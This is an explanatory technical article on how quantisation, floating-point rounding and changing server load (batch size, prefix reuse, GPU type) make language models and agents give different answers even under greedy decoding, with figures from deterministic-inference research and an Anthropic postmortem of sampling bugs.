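# How quantisation and numerical noise make deployed language models and agents behave differently

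## What are quantisation and numerical noise in a deployed language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, a computer multiplies and adds billions of numbers, most of them weights, the values that training left in the network. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so nearly every step of the arithmetic involves rounding. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's weights or intermediate values with fewer bits than the original, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and time. Numerical noise means the small differences in computed values that rounding and the order of the arithmetic cause even when the input and any deliberate randomness stay the same. Either one can change a word of the output. In an agent, which is a language model connected to software that runs commands and returns their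 results, a changed word can change what the agent does.

### From text to a chosen token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with the integer for its entry in the model's vocabulary. The models in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) have vocabularies of between 32,000 and 152,000 entries. The network turns the sequence so far into a list of numbers, and one last matrix multiplication turns that list into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. In TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, each logit is a sum of 2,048 products.

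A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. With $z(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ and $T$ for a setting called the temperature, it reads

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the split to 88% and 12%, and doubling it to 2 flattens it to 62% and 38%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. As the temperature falls towards zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. The logits can't be divided by zero, so at "temperature zero" the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, $y = \arg\max_v z(v)$, which is called greedy decoding. With either method, the software appends the new token to the text and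 runs the network again, so each token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

The same prompt often gets different answers under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding contains no random step. Anthropic warns on its *Method* page for programmers who use its models that even at temperature 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic". With some hosted models, users can no longer ask for greedy decoding at all. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

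### The agent loop

An agent wraps this process in a second loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that prints a file. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This continues until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

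In a plain chat, one different token may only change the phrasing of a reply, but in an agent it can change a command so that it returns a different file. The contents of that file then stay in the prompt for the rest of the trajectory (the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run). By then the agent may also have edited something on the user's machine, so the difference is no longer only in the text.

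The loop also affects the arithmetic, because each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one. Servers store the intermediate values for that shared opening and read them back instead of recomputing them, which is called prefix reuse. Whether the values are still stored depends on the server, and the user usually cannot control this.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of a sum

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction (also called the mantissa) that holds its digits. The number of digits is fixed, and any extra digits are lost. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example with three significant digits: 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which is stored as 1250.

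Three formats matter most for language models. The last column of the table shows the number 1.00012 as stored in each format, taken from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number up | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.00098 | 1.0 |
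| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 0.0078 | 1.0 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while FP16 stops at 65,504. BF16 is less precise, with neighbouring numbers near 1 eight times further apart than in FP16, but it is still a common choice for running language models.

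Rounding harms repeatability mainly because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives roughly 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the sum rounds down to 1.0 because 0.0016 is less than half the gap, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In FP32 both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the order can still change the result of other sums.

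Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different totals. The totals were all tiny because the test used 64-bit arithmetic. A language model running in BF16 stores far fewer digits of each number, and it computes long sums in every layer before it produces the logits.

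The order of the additions can change from one request to the next because a graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among its many cores and combines the partial results, and the best way to split them depends on how much other work there is. Thinking Machines tested whether the differences come from cores finishing at unpredictable times by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on identical data, and every result matched to the last bit. The differences come instead from changes in the serving state, which is everything on the server that can alter a request's arithmetic without being part of the request, including the number of requests in the same batch, the hardware layout and the contents of the cache. Most serving software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The server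 may therefore perform different calculations when a user sends the same prompt again.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation deliberately applies a much coarser rounding to make the model smaller. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that the weights of a model with 175 billion parameters take up 326 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than any single GPU of the time could hold. Four-bit weights need about a quarter of that space. They can also speed up generation, since the processor often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them.

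The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the step size, shared by a group of weights. Take a group whose largest weight, ignoring the sign, is 0.8, and use 4 bits. The step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is 2.34 steps, which rounds to 2, so the file holds the integer 2 and the software reads it back as 0.2. The weight has lost 0.034. With this step no ordinary rounding error exceeds 0.05, and the average is about half that.

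One outlier can spoil a group. If the largest weight were 8 instead of 0.8, the step would be 1 and the weight of 0.234 would become zero. Much of the ingenuity in quantisation methods goes into limiting this sort of damage. Four names recur in the experiments on deployed models:

- GPTQ rounds the weights of a trained model to 3 or 4 bits in sequence, and after each rounding adjusts the weights still waiting their turn so that they offset the error.
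- AWQ finds the roughly 1% of weight channels that multiply the largest intermediate values, and scales them up before rounding (and the inputs down to match) so that they lose less.
- FP8 is a family of 8-bit floating-point formats. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, recommend a layout with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits for weights and intermediate values, which makes the gap above 1 as wide as 0.125.
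- KV-cache quantisation leaves the weights alone and shrinks the keys and values, the intermediate results that the network's attention layers keep for every earlier token to avoid computing them again.

The cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 540-billion-parameter model that needs 3 terabytes for the cache, three times the size of the model, when it handles a batch of 512 requests with 2,048 tokens of context each. The paper's method stores most of the cache at 2 bits per value and keeps only the most recent tokens at full precision.

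A quantised version of a model is one particular low-bit copy, determined by its bit width, its quantisation method and its calibration data, the sample text on which the method measures its errors. "The 4-bit model" could therefore refer to several different copies. Lin and colleagues compared 3-bit versions of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The 16-bit original scored 10.86, the 3-bit version made by plain rounding scored 23.54, and the 3-bit version made with AWQ scored 11.39. GPTQ looks for rounded weights that keep each layer's output on its calibration sample close to the original, so a different sample can lead to different weights. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample too closely and lose accuracy on other kinds of text.

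### Three sources of variation

Quantising the weights replaces the model with a fixed, slightly different one. The weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 when somebody makes the quantised file, and stays 0.2 for every request. If the serving state never changed, greedy decoding from the quantised model would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but that answer might differ from the original model's.

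Numerical noise comes from differences in how the server adds numbers from one run to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. It affects an original 16-bit model as much as a quantised one. The shift in any single logit is usually small, and it changes a greedy choice only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied.

Sampling is the deliberate source of variation in a model's output. The temperature and the logits determine the probabilities exactly, so the amount of randomness is known in advance, and a developer who controls the decoding can switch sampling off. A developer can also fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, to get the same draws again, but sampling is then repeatable only if the probabilities repeat too. Suppose the draw is 0.5003 and the software gives the first token the range from zero up to its probability. The software picks the first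 token if that probability is 0.5004, but picks the next token if noise has lowered it to 0.5002, even with the same seed.

Number format is one of two cases that blur the otherwise clear line between a changed model and noise. With the usual settings for deterministic computation, Du and colleagues got bit-identical results whenever they repeated a run in the same format, whether BF16 or FP16. Between the two formats, however, the same model's greedy outputs differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Within this experiment, changing the format therefore acts like a fixed change of model. But they point out that an operator may serve one model in BF16 on one machine and in FP16 on another. A user whose requests switch between those machines would see answers vary for no visible reason, which for that user is noise. Telling a changed model from noise therefore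 requires knowing what stayed fixed between runs, and users of a hosted model often cannot find that out.

The KV cache is also hard to classify. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba's serving engine quantises keys and values during generation and computes the scale from the current numbers, so no file of rounded values exists beforehand. This still counts as quantisation because the rule is fixed and identical inputs give identical results. However, the inputs already contain numerical noise, which rounding can amplify. With a step of 0.1, 0.2499 becomes 0.2 and 0.2501 becomes 0.3, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 0.1.

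Keeping the sources apart also matters for reading published results. Researchers often run a model several times at a non-zero temperature and report the standard deviation of its scores as a measure of the model's own uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues warn that this figure mixes the randomness of sampling with the effects of limited precision, and can overstate the model's uncertainty. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness of sampling. An experimenter who wants to isolate numerical noise has to keep one version of the model, decode greedily and vary the serving state. Isolating quantisation means changing the version while keeping the serving state fixed, which is hard because a quantised version often runs through different GPU code and so also adds its numbers in a different order.

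## Why can the same request get different answers at temperature zero?

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines argued that when greedy decoding gives varying answers, the usual cause is that changes in the server's load alter the order in which numbers are added. Engineers commonly blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish instead.

### Thread timing or server load?

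Suppose 100 GPU cores each have a number to add to the same total. The GPU's atomic add operation guarantees that every number is included, but doesn't guarantee the order. The order depends on which core finishes first, which can differ each time, so the total can change even when the numbers don't. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation this way. They write a sum as a permutation of its terms "determined by thread scheduling", and the Thinking Machines essay quotes a passage from their paper as an example of the common view.

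The essay's objection is that a language model's forward pass, the calculation from input tokens to logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Programmers have other ways to spread sums over many cores. They can give each core a whole sum, or they can split 100 numbers into five groups of 20, have five cores add up one group each, and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. In both cases it doesn't matter which core finishes first. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM-42*, a paper on repeatable serving, that the forward pass's kernels (GPU programs that each perform one operation) use no atomic adds. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice should therefore compute the same logits. But other people's requests change, so a repeated prompt is rarely processed in the same batch.

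The two explanations predict different results for a server that handles one request at a time. Answers should still vary if thread timing is the cause, because the server's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but they should repeat exactly if batch size is the cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes such a test, with 80 multi-step agent tasks, a batch size of one and no prefix reuse. In all ten configurations, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported log-probability. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports bitwise identical repeats as long as the GPU model, the software, the quantisation format and the division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues' own experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they compared 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, GPU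 count and batch size.

Thinking Machines also tested the effect of changing only the batch size. A short script multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplies the first row alone by that second matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the result should be the same both times, but the two versions differed by as much as 1,669, in a calculation whose individual products could reach a million. Rerunning the script on the same machine gives the same difference.

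Thread timing may still matter in some cases. The *Batch Invariance* documentation page for vLLM, one of the most widely used open-source serving programs, lists the changes made by vLLM's repeatable mode. One of them replaces atomic adds in the code for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. This implies that the normal mode uses atomic adds there, so on a server with such adapters, answers could vary with both thread timing and server load. For the standard forward pass, the evidence favours server load as the cause.

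### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to an ordinary server running Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The server returned 80 different completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, where the text names his birthplace, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, and the difference is minor. But the 8 completions can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

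The researchers then replaced the server's kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Together with the exact repeats at batch size one, this is strong evidence that the batch was responsible. The kernel result alone would not rule out thread timing, since new kernels could also remove a race between threads. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how often other prompts would diverge.

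### How batch size reorders a sum

When a server generates text for several users at once, it puts their current tokens into one matrix, with one row per token. Most operations treat each number in the matrix separately, so the other rows don't affect the result. But normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention contain long sums, and the fastest way to divide the work in each depends on the number of rows.

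Normalisation rescales a row so that its numbers keep a steady size as they pass through the network. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of its row and multiplies it by a weight:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

The sum covers the squares of all $d$ numbers in the row. When there are many rows, the kernel gives each core a whole row, and the core adds the squares in a fixed order. Going from 200 rows to 2,000 doesn't change that order, because each core just works through more rows in turn. When there are only a few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and adds their partial sums, which changes the order of addition.

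Adding the three BF16 numbers from the earlier example in a different order changed the total from 1.0 to 1.0078. Kernels often keep running totals in FP32, which makes such discrepancies much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

The batch-invariant version of RMSNorm never splits a row across cores. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

In a matrix multiplication, every number of the output is a sum of $K$ products. Kernels cut the output into tiles, usually something like 128 by 128 numbers, and let one core compute all the sums in a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 such tiles, while the H100 GPUs that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores. To occupy the rest, the kernel can cut the sums themselves into pieces, a technique with the name split-K:

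$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k b_k \;\longrightarrow\; \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K/2} a_k b_k\right) + \left(\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} a_k b_k\right)$$

The two expressions are mathematically equal but can round differently. Whether the software uses split-K, and with how many pieces, depends on the shape of the matrices and therefore on the batch size. The GPU's tensor cores, which are its dedicated matrix circuits, offer instructions for tiles of several sizes, and each instruction may add its products in a different order. A small batch would waste most of a large tile, so the software switches to an instruction for a smaller one. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually avoid tensor cores.

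The batch-invariant remedy is to use one compiled configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines' kernels, built this way, ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger gap when they ran the same kernels on one of the matrix shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527 trillion. They attribute the gap to the kernel's lack of split-K and several newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses.

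Attention is the hardest case. For each new token, it compares a query with the stored keys of all earlier tokens, then takes a weighted average of their stored values, so the sum has more terms as the text gets longer. During generation, each request has only one new query, so the kernel has little to divide among the cores except the cached tokens. If a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache and the kernel splits the work four ways, each piece covers 250 tokens. On a busier server, other requests already occupy the cores, so the kernel splits the cache into fewer pieces, at different points.

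A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. If the size is 256 tokens, it always splits the same 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

Even without other users, the order of additions can depend on how the server divides up a single prompt. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token prompt processed all at once takes four blocks. But if 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the server handles them separately from the 48 new ones, the 80 need three blocks (the last only half full) and the 48 need two, so the additions happen in a different order. Thinking Machines avoids the problem by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always works on one continuous sequence.

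Long prompts cause similar trouble because servers process them in chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced a repeatable mode for the serving program SGLang, gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk size of 8,192 tokens. The default method fills the first chunk with all of one prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the other. The position of the cut in the second prompt therefore depends on the length of the first prompt, which may come from another user. In the repeatable mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed size, 2,048 tokens in this example.

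### The rest of the serving state

Batch size changes from second to second. Other parts of the serving state change when a provider moves a request to another machine or updates its software.

The type of GPU matters because serving programs choose different matrix kernels for different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that the internal arithmetic of tensor cores is unspecified, so two chips may round differently even for the same multiplication. Results differ more between GPU models than between individual chips of the same model. The *Bit-Exact* paper attributes the variance it found to software and the layout of the tensor cores, and rules out manufacturing defects.

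Large models don't fit on one GPU, and the number of GPUs they are split across can affect their output. They are usually split by tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of each sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Two GPUs therefore split a sum into halves, and four split it into quarters. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the leading token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, especially in BF16. The order of addition can also vary. Gond and colleagues point out that it depends on a token's position in the batch when the GPUs use the classic method of passing partial sums around a ring. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes tensor parallelism as the last missing piece of fully repeatable inference.

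Prefix reuse changes how many tokens the server computes in one pass, as in the example with 80 cached tokens. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that the same request could get different answers depending on whether the server read the prefix from its cache or recomputed it, even with no other requests on the machine. Agents are especially likely to be affected because their prompts consist mostly of reused prefixes.

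A new version of the serving program, PyTorch (the library most serving programs are built on) or NVIDIA's compiler can introduce kernels that add numbers in a different order. Software differences also make providers hard to compare, because two implementations can each repeat their own results exactly and still produce different results from each other. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines this problem for models quantised to 8-bit integers.

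None of this is part of the request, so a user who saves the request hasn't saved everything that determined the answer.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang now offer a repeatable mode based on batch-invariant kernels, but neither turns it on by default. vLLM still describes its version as a beta. According to its documentation, the mode originally supported only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series data-centre GPUs, but now also supports older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The list of tested models includes quantised versions, among them two Qwen3 models in AWQ format and one in FP8.

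The modes also work with sampling. Ordinary random draws can change with the batch even when the seed is fixed. LMSYS describes a replacement that computes the random numbers from the seed with a fixed formula, so the same logits and seed always lead to the same token. According to SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, a user can get different but repeatable answers by sending different seeds.

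In LMSYS's own tests with Qwen3-8B, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced one output in every test. Qin, Du and colleagues at Duke University (2026) later applied a stricter check in *Vosti*, comparing complete sets of logits bit by bit instead of comparing outputs. They varied the other requests in the batch, the size of the chunks into which the server cuts a prompt, whether the server processes a token as part of a prompt or during generation, and whether it reuses a prefix. The table gives the number of matching pairs. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

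| Mode and attention kernels | Batch | Chunks | Prompt or generation | Prefix reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| vLLM default, FA3 | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| **Gemma3-4B** | | | | |
| vLLM default, FA3 | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
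| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four repeatable configurations passed every category on Llama, but none passed any category in full on Gemma. vLLM's list of tested models includes the Llama 3.1 series and one Gemma 2 model but not Gemma 3, so its developers had not promised that this would work. Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to a shortcut in FA3. Some of Gemma's attention layers only cover a window of recent tokens, and the software checks the longest request in the batch to decide whether to apply that window. One long request from another user can therefore change the kernel used for everyone in the batch.

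The mismatches between prompt and generation matter for agents because a token the model generates in one step becomes part of the prompt in the next. If the server has dropped that token's keys and values from the cache by then, it recomputes them as part of the prompt, which follows a different numerical path on SGLang with Triton kernels. However, a mismatch in this test may be as small as a difference in the last bit of one logit, and most such differences never change which token the model outputs.

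Qin and colleagues built their own engine, also called Vosti, to close these gaps. It chooses its kernels once, when the server starts, and never changes them in response to load. They used proof-checking software to show that, if the compiler and the GPU behave as specified, neither scheduling nor caching can alter a request's logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

### What repeatability costs

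Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short completions from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. vLLM took 26 seconds in its normal mode and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant kernels, which a better attention kernel reduced to 42 seconds. LMSYS measured a smaller slowdown for SGLang, whose deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with its two faster sets of attention kernels, and between 24% and 46% longer in individual tests. LMSYS ran these benchmarks without prefix reuse, which agents depend on, so the results are a poor guide to the slowdown for agents. According to its current documentation, SGLang supports prefix reuse in deterministic mode with the FA3 and Triton attention kernels, but not with FlashInfer, another common set.

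Gond and colleagues tested an early release of SGLang's deterministic mode on batches of 4,096 requests and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown was larger when only some requests needed repeatable answers. Eleven requests without that requirement ran at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second. Under heavy load, the mode increased the median wait for a complete answer from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds.

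These figures date from 2025 and January 2026, and both programs have changed since. Qin and colleagues' more recent comparison gives only relative speeds. Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both default modes, so repeatability still slows generation.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

Gond and colleagues propose keeping the fast kernels and correcting the few tokens that come out differently. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost no tokens in common at the same positions. Most of a batch-invariant server's work therefore protects tokens that would have matched anyway.

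The LLM-42 system adapts speculative decoding, in which one process drafts several tokens and another checks them. The server first generates a run of tokens, for example 32, with its normal kernels and whatever batch it has at the time. It then feeds these tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add numbers in the same order for inputs of the same shape, so the second pass gives the same result every time. If both passes produce the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next token from the second pass, and starts again from there. In either case it overwrites the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, since small errors in the cache could otherwise change a later token.

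Longer runs make checking more efficient, but each disagreement then wastes more work. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with runs of 32 and 46% with runs of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs from several requests together. On the server with eleven requests, one of which had to be repeatable, it reached 911 tokens per second, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

LLM-42 loses much of its advantage if every request has to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues report that even then it beat SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their workloads, but *CoRun* (2026) found it slower than a batch-invariant baseline. The two papers used different set-ups, so the share of repeatable requests at which LLM-42 becomes slower probably depends on the software and the load. CoRun's method pads the input to a fixed shape so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order.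 It suits evaluations, where every answer should be repeatable, while LLM-42 suits a public service where few users ask for repeatable answers.

### What deterministic modes leave unfixed

Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a deterministic system must produce identical logits for identical prompts only while the model's weights, the number formats and every relevant part of the hardware and software stay the same. The answers may change after a switch to another quantised version, GPU type or compiler, but the new answers will also be repeatable.

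Some researchers are trying to extend repeatability across hardware. The paper on tensor parallelism proposes kernels that add along a fixed tree, within and between GPUs, so that the order stays the same however many GPUs are used. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents matrix kernels whose order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. These kernels convert 16-bit weights to FP32 and avoid the tensor cores' unspecified arithmetic, and their results matched bit for bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. They cover only the model's linear layers, so attention and normalisation would need the same treatment before a whole model could give identical logits on different chips.

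Repeatability also doesn't guarantee correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a batch-invariant server picks the same one every time, even if it is the worse one.

### When the fault is a bug

Users who notice an AI system giving worse answers than yesterday can't easily tell whether the cause is noise or a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a rare public account of such faults in a large commercial service, describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third involved precision and token selection, and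 was the closest to numerical noise.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that at temperature zero the software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had converted some of the later operations to FP32 to save time. Steps that should have used the same highest probability were comparing numbers of different precision. In a simplified example that isn't Anthropic's actual code, the leading token's probability is 0.5004, which BF16 stores as 0.5. If one step calculates the maximum in FP32 and another checks for a BF16 value at least that high, the leading token fails the check. The engineers added a workaround for temperature zero.

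In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the selection code, which seemed to fix the root cause, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that was only supposed to make mistakes among the least likely tokens. A compiler fault made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. In September, it reversed the change, switched to an exact method and ran more of the operations in FP32.

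The fault would have looked much like ordinary noise to a user, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on the batch size. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

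With ordinary noise, every result is a valid rounding of the intended calculation, and the chosen token can change only when the top candidates are nearly tied. The faulty selection code, however, could discard the leading token no matter how far ahead it was. More precision or averaging would reduce the effects of ordinary noise, but a bug of this kind has to be fixed.

Deterministic modes also help with debugging, which vLLM's documentation lists as one of their main purposes. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with particular batches. On a server with working batch invariance, the same prompt must give the same logits at every batch size, so any mismatch is a reason to look for a fault. Small mismatches are normal on an ordinary server, so an engineer who finds a changed token there first has to check how close the two candidate tokens' scores were.

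## When does a rounding error change the chosen token?

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit. The gap between the two highest logits is the margin. An error of 0.02 makes no difference when the margin is 5, but when the margin is 0.01 it can cause a token flip, which is a position where two runs or versions of a model prefer different tokens after the same preceding text.

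### Margins and ties

Du and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let $z(a)$ be the logit of the leading token in one run, $z(b)$ the logit of any other token, and $e$ the amount by which each logit changes in a second run. Token $b$ overtakes token $a$ if

$$e(b) - e(a) > z(a) - z(b)$$

When $b$ is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the margin. The left-hand side depends only on the difference between the two errors, so raising both logits by 0.5 does not change which is larger. Raising the runner-up by 0.006 and lowering the leader by 0.006 reverses a margin of 0.01. Tokens in third place or lower are usually too far behind for errors this small to matter.

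In BF16, rounding the logits can hide a small margin or exaggerate it. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose exact arithmetic gives two tokens logits of 18.06 and 18.05. The nearest BF16 numbers are 18.0 and 18.125, with a midpoint of 18.0625, so both logits round to 18.0 and the tokens tie. The software then breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, regardless of the original 0.01 difference. If a different order of addition makes the second logit 0.02 higher, at 18.07, it rounds up to 18.125, and the second token wins by what appears to be a clear margin. An increase of only 0.003 in the first logit would have rounded that one up to 18.125 instead.

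FP16 numbers in this range are only about 0.016 apart, so 18.06 and 18.05 round to different values and keep their order.

Exact ties are fairly common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found them in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps in BF16, depending on the model and the text. The median was 1.16%, or about one token in 86.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Since 0.125 is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, the whole change may come from a single logit rounding to a neighbouring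 value.

### Twelve ways to run one benchmark

Yuan and colleagues studied how much such flips affect test results in their NeurIPS paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

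The table gives results for one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on two sets of mathematics problems. The standard deviations measure the spread across the 12 set-ups.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME'24 (30 questions)** | | | |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
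| **MATH500 (500 questions)** | | | |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Questions whose answers diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is the paper's best-known result, but it amounts to fewer than three questions, because AIME'24 has only 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Accuracy was also not always steadier in FP16 than in BF16. For the other reasoning model, a distilled 8-billion-weight Llama, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16.

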